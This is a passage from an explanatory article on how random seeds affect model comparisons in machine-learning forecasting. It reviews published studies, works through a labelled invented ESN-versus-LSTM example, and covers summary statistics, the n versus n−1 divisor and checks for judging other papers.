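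Reimers and Gurevych also ran each of 1,830 randomly chosen network configurations twice, with different seeds. On the name-finding task, the two runs typically differed by 0.38 points, more than the published gap of 0.27 between the two systems. The largest difference was on a related task, where a network scored 82.5 with one seed and 74.3 with the other. They recommended that researchers compare distributions of scores instead of single scores.

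Gundersen, Shamsaliei and colleagues (2023) extended the argument to forecasting in *On Reporting Robust and Trustworthy Conclusions from Model Comparison Studies*. They repeated experiments many times with time-series and image models and found that researchers could easily draw wrong conclusions from the results. In one comparison of two neural forecasters, N-BEATS and DeepAR, on exchange-rate data, a single model's scores varied more between seeds than the two models differed from each other. They proposed several safeguards for studies with small differences, including at least 25 runs, according to *Learning to be Reproducible* (Ahmed, Samuel and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Gundersen co-wrote.

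Bethard disagrees with part of this approach and quotes Reimers and Gurevych as an example of a risky practice. Bethard argues that a type of model includes all its possible settings, so runs that differ only in the seed are a "small biased slice" of what it can do, and would vary the settings as well. The objection is right for claims about a whole type of model. But a forecaster who has already chosen the settings and wants to know what another run with them would score can find out by varying only the seed.

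### What papers report now

Bethard's count of 85 language-processing papers is still one of the few surveys of practice. Of those papers, 24 used a single fixed seed, 24 compared models by varying only the seed, and 37 used seeds to select a model, build an ensemble or measure sensitivity. Trosten, in *Questionable Practices in Methodological Deep Learning Research*, looked at ten highly cited computer-vision papers from 2016 to 2020. None gave a measure of uncertainty or tested whether an improvement was significant.

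Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring deep learning performance*, put the usual number of seeds in recent studies at three to ten. Saidd (2026) calls single-seed evaluation a weakness of existing financial forecasting benchmarks, and considers three seeds enough in a comparison of nine architectures because the seed made very little difference.

Papers that run several seeds don't always report the spread. In *Entropy Guided Dynamic Patch Segmentation for Time Series Transformers*, Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues (2025) averaged their results over three seeds, but their main table, which compares the new model, EntroPE, with 13 rivals, shows no spreads. In *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, Yuan and Zobel (2025) describe the same habit in text classification, where many recent papers give only an average. Yuan and Zobel ran transformers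 with 100 seeds and found standard deviations above 0.075 in F1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in 9 of 11 cases. Researchers in that field have treated differences below 0.02 as improvements. If two models' mean F1 scores differed by 0.02 and each model had a standard deviation of 0.075, comparing one run of each would rank them wrongly 43 percent of the time.

The forecasting studies below are examples, not a representative sample. They include Steinhauser (2026), in *TinyCast*, which presents a very small pretrained forecaster.

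| Study | Seeds per model | Spread shown for |
|---|---|---|
| *OrangeTree* | 1, with 5 in a check on three datasets | the proposed model |
| Abeywickrama and colleagues | 3 | no model in the main table |
| Steinhauser | 3 in a test of one component | the proposed model |
| Abraha and Lucet | 3, or 1 for clearly worse models | every model with 3 seeds |
| Maheshwari and colleagues | 10 | every model |
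| Häußer | 30 | the echo state network |
| Coakley and Gundersen | 100 | every model |

### Seeds for the new model only

Researchers often rerun their own model but copy the scores of competing models from earlier papers or a public leaderboard. Steinhauser, for example, shows that removing one component of TinyCast raises its error by about eight times the spread over three seeds, which is good evidence that the component helps. But the comparison with other models uses leaderboard entries, which don't show how much those models' scores would change with retraining.

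Without the rival model's spread, a reader can't calculate the combined spread. If the two models' spreads are equal and the reader assumes the rival's is zero, the true combined spread is 41 percent larger than the calculated one. A score copied from a published paper can also come from a lucky run. A new system that matched the typical performance of Ma and Hovy's system would have scored 0.57 points below their published result and looked like a failure.

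The practice is more defensible when the rival is a pretrained model such as Chronos-2, which is fixed for everyone who downloads it.

### What each summary hides

In this invented example, an ESN and an LSTM each forecast the same 60 months of sales with ten seeds. The benchmark, a deterministic autoregression, has an RMSE of 10.00.

| Seed | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
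| ESN | 9.21 | 9.58 | 9.42 | 9.95 | 9.13 | 9.36 | 13.90 | 9.67 | 9.49 | 9.29 |
| LSTM | 9.84 | 9.63 | 9.71 | 9.77 | 9.92 | 9.55 | 9.68 | 9.80 | 10.14 | 9.66 |

The usual summaries of these scores are:

| | ESN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 9.46 | 9.74 |
| Lower and upper quartiles | 9.29 and 9.67 | 9.66 and 9.84 |
| Mean | 9.90 | 9.77 |
| Standard deviation | 1.43 | 0.17 |
| Standard error of the mean | 0.45 | 0.05 |
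| Lowest and highest | 9.13 and 13.90 | 9.55 and 10.14 |

The ESN has the better median but the worse mean. Seed 17 failed, and without it the ESN's mean would be 9.46 and its standard deviation 0.25.

A plot with one dot per run shows the failure at once and is the best choice for ten seeds. It becomes crowded with many models and datasets, and readers can't recover exact numbers from it, so the scores should also be available as a file. Reimers and Gurevych drew violin plots, which replace the dots with a smooth outline. That works for 86 runs, but with ten the outline depends heavily on how much the software smooths it.

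The median and quartiles describe a typical run well but can hide failures. With ten seeds, the two worst scores could be arbitrarily bad without changing the upper quartile.

The mean does include the failure, but "9.90 ± 1.43" suggests that many runs score around 8.5 or 11.3, and none of the ten did. Bui, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, give a real example that may be similar. They trained a language model with ten seeds on a task with two possible answers. Its accuracy averaged 72.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 16.7 points. Six successful runs at 86 percent and four failures at 53 percent, close to guessing, would give almost the same figures with no run near the average.

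Skewed scores are common in forecasting. Coakley and Gundersen ran 100 seeds for each of 94 combinations of forecasting model, dataset and horizon, and 59 of the resulting distributions differed significantly from a normal distribution. They counted a run as an outlier if its score was more than 1.5 times the interquartile range beyond the nearer quartile. Normally distributed scores would produce about 0.35 outliers on each side per 100 runs, but the forecasting models averaged 0.36 good outliers and 2.83 bad ones. NLinear, a simple linear model trained from random starting weights, had the most bad outliers even though its mean and spread were competitive.

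The standard error shrinks as researchers add seeds, even if individual runs vary as much as before. A reader who mistakes the LSTM's standard error of 0.05 for its spread across seeds would expect nearly every new run to land between about 9.67 and 9.87, but five of the ten runs are outside that range.

The range from the lowest to the highest score widens as researchers add seeds. If scores are normally distributed, it averages 1.7 standard deviations with three seeds, 3.1 with ten and 5.0 with 100. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) found a difference of almost 2 percentage points between the best and worst of 10,000 seeds for an image classifier. If those scores were normally distributed, their standard deviation would be only about 0.26 points.

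The share of pairs in which one model beats the other is easy to understand, but it ignores the size of the differences. The ESN has the lower error in 77 of the 100 possible pairings of an ESN run with an LSTM run, and this share would be the same if the failed run's error were 1,390 instead of 13.90. Reimers and Gurevych addressed this by also reporting the median difference. Across 232 configurations on the name-finding task, the better of the two output layers they compared won 90.5 percent of the time, with a median advantage of 0.66 points.

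All these summaries also don't show how much the forecasts differ between runs with similar scores. In one of Bui and colleagues' tasks, accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.8 points, but on average two runs gave the same answer to only 80 percent of the questions. Publishing the individual forecasts lets readers calculate the draw variance and the accuracy of a seed ensemble.

### Dividing by n or n − 1

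CSDI's published spread showed that a standard deviation over a few seeds depends on whether researchers divide the sum of squared differences by n or n − 1, where n is the number of seeds.

Suppose three seeds score 10, 11 and 12. The squared differences from the average of 11 add up to 2. Dividing by three and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.82, which is 18 percent lower than the 1.00 from dividing by two. The gap is 11 percent with five seeds, 5 percent with ten and under 2 percent with 30.

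Dividing by n is right only if these three seeds are the only ones of interest. A forecaster normally wants the spread over all possible seeds, whose true average is unknown. The squared differences of the three scores from their own average never add up to more than their squared differences from the true average, so dividing by n makes the variance too low on average. Dividing by n − 1 corrects this. The standard deviation is still too low on average with few seeds, by about 11 percent for three normally distributed scores, compared with 28 percent when dividing by n.

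Software makes the two easy to confuse. By default, the Python library NumPy divides by n and pandas divides by n − 1. Papers also differ. *Stability of In-Context Learning* (2025) uses five seeds and divides by four, while Bui and colleagues use ten seeds and divide by ten. They also call the result a variance, although their formula takes the square root. A reader who took the label literally would take the square root again and get a standard deviation of 4.1 points for the two-answer task instead of 16.7.

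### A model write-up

A paper could present the invented comparison as follows, next to a dot plot of the scores:

> We ran the ESN and the LSTM with seeds 11 to 20, which we fixed in advance, and excluded no runs. The seed sets the reservoir's weights in the ESN, and the starting weights and minibatch order in the LSTM. We chose all settings on validation data with seeds 1 to 10. The autoregression has no random element. Standard deviations use n − 1.

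| Model | Median RMSE | Mean RMSE | Standard deviation | Worst run | Runs better than the autoregression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESN | 9.46 | 9.90 | 1.43 | 13.90 | 9 of 10 |
| LSTM | 9.74 | 9.77 | 0.17 | 10.14 | 9 of 10 |
| Autoregression | 10.00 | 10.00 | none | 10.00 | – |

> In these 60 months, the ESN had a lower error than the LSTM in 77 percent of pairings. But one of the ESN's ten runs failed badly, and we cannot say which model has the lower average error.

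With only seed 11, the paper would have said:

> The ESN reduces RMSE by 6 percent compared with the LSTM and by 8 percent compared with the autoregression.

A comparison using only seed 17 would have shown the ESN's error to be 44 percent higher than the LSTM's. That result is correct for those runs, but it wouldn't tell a user how the ESN performs over many seeds.

The write-up should also include the caveat that ten seeds give a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate. One failure in ten is compatible with a true rate from 0.3 to 45 percent. If the ESN takes little compute to run, another 100 seeds would be more useful than a longer discussion of the first ten. A claim about later months would need an interval that includes uncertainty from the test period as well as from the seeds.

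The report should also state how long each model was trained, because the spread across seeds can change with training length. Coakley and Gundersen trained the forecasting model Autoformer on the dataset ETTh1 for one to ten passes through the data. After one pass, its mean absolute error averaged 0.459, and the best and worst of 100 seeds differed by 0.088. After ten passes, the average was 0.511 and the gap between the best and worst seeds was 0.269. For NLinear, that gap fell from 0.019 after one pass to 0.001 after ten.

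### Checking someone else's paper

A reader can often judge a comparison from a few details, even without the individual scores.

| What to check | What it means if the detail is missing or unfavourable |
|---|---|
| Number of seeds per model | One seed gives no information about the spread. Three seeds miss a failure that affects one run in ten 73 percent of the time. |
| What the seed controlled | The spread leaves out every random choice that stayed fixed. |
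| New runs for the rivals | The combined spread is unknown, and a copied score may be a lucky one. |
| Mean, median or best run | A best run favours models with more draws and larger spreads. |
| Meaning of "±" | With three seeds, the standard deviation could be 0.4 to 1.7 times the printed figure. |
| Seeds used to choose the settings | If they are the same as the reported seeds, the scores are probably too good. |
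| Excluded runs | The average may leave out failures that users would encounter. |
| Uncertainty from the test period | The result may apply only to the months tested. |

A figure after "±" can imply different standard deviations because it has three common meanings. It could be the standard deviation itself, the standard error, or half the width of a 95 percent confidence interval. For three seeds, the standard error is the standard deviation divided by √3, and the half-width is about 2.5 standard deviations.

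If a paper doesn't report the spread over seeds, a reader can estimate it from a similar study. For example, EntroPE had an average MSE of about 0.330, compared with 0.333 for its closest rival, CALF, and 0.341 for PatchTST. In Abraha and Lucet's study, which used similar datasets and the same forecast horizons, PatchTST had a seed spread of about 0.003. If every model had that spread and each score were an average over three seeds, the difference between two scores would have a standard error of 0.0024. EntroPE's lead over PatchTST would then be more than four standard errors, so it is probably not due to seed noise. Its lead over CALF would be little more than one standard error, so its first place is uncertain.

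### When more runs cost too much

Trosten accepts that many researchers lack the time and resources for repeated training and argues that institutions, companies and publishers must help solve the problem. Ahmed and colleagues call 25 or more runs impractical for large experiments. Their 400 forecasting runs took more than 250 hours on graphics processors, or about 38 minutes each. At that rate, 25 runs of one model on one dataset would take about 16 hours. Many laboratories could manage that, but comparing ten models on eight datasets would take about 1,300 hours.

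The objection is weak for reservoirs with ridge readouts, because 100 draws would take at most 11 seconds at the training times in Maheshwari and colleagues' study. Random-feature models of moderate size take similarly little compute.

For large trained models, researchers can measure the spread on a smaller version, but that spread may not apply to the full one. Coakley and Gundersen found no consistent relationship between a model's size and its sensitivity to the seed. Among forecasting models, the smaller model in each pair had the lower standard deviation in 111 of 138 comparisons, largely because of the smallest and largest architectures. A small version could therefore make the full model look more stable than it is.

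It also helps to use the available runs on the results that most need checking. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) studied language models by removing components, with randomly chosen components as a control. In one model, a control with a single seed raised the measured score from 4 to 36 percent, but eight more seeds averaged 8 percent, with a maximum of 28. In another model, the original seed was at the median. The paper recommends at least five seeds when an effect is large or unexpected, and considers one enough for small effects in the expected direction. Using one seed for small effects is riskier in forecasting comparisons, where a lucky seed can produce a small improvement in the expected direction.

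One compute-intensive run can still support a claim about the fitted model it produced. If that model beats a benchmark on enough new data, the result matters to everyone who uses the same weights, but it doesn't show that the architecture or training method is better in general.

A large lead is stronger evidence, but how much stronger depends on the standard deviation across seeds, which can't be estimated from a single run. Suppose a model is no better than a fixed benchmark on average and its scores are normally distributed across seeds. The chance that one run beats the benchmark by at least 0.79, as the ESN did with seed 11, is 0.1 percent if the standard deviation is 0.25 and 21 percent if it is 1. Bethard accepts a single seed when resources are extremely limited, provided researchers acknowledge the risk. For the invented ESN, an honest sentence would be: "One run had an RMSE of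 9.21, against 10.00 for the autoregression, and we do not know how much the result would change with another seed."
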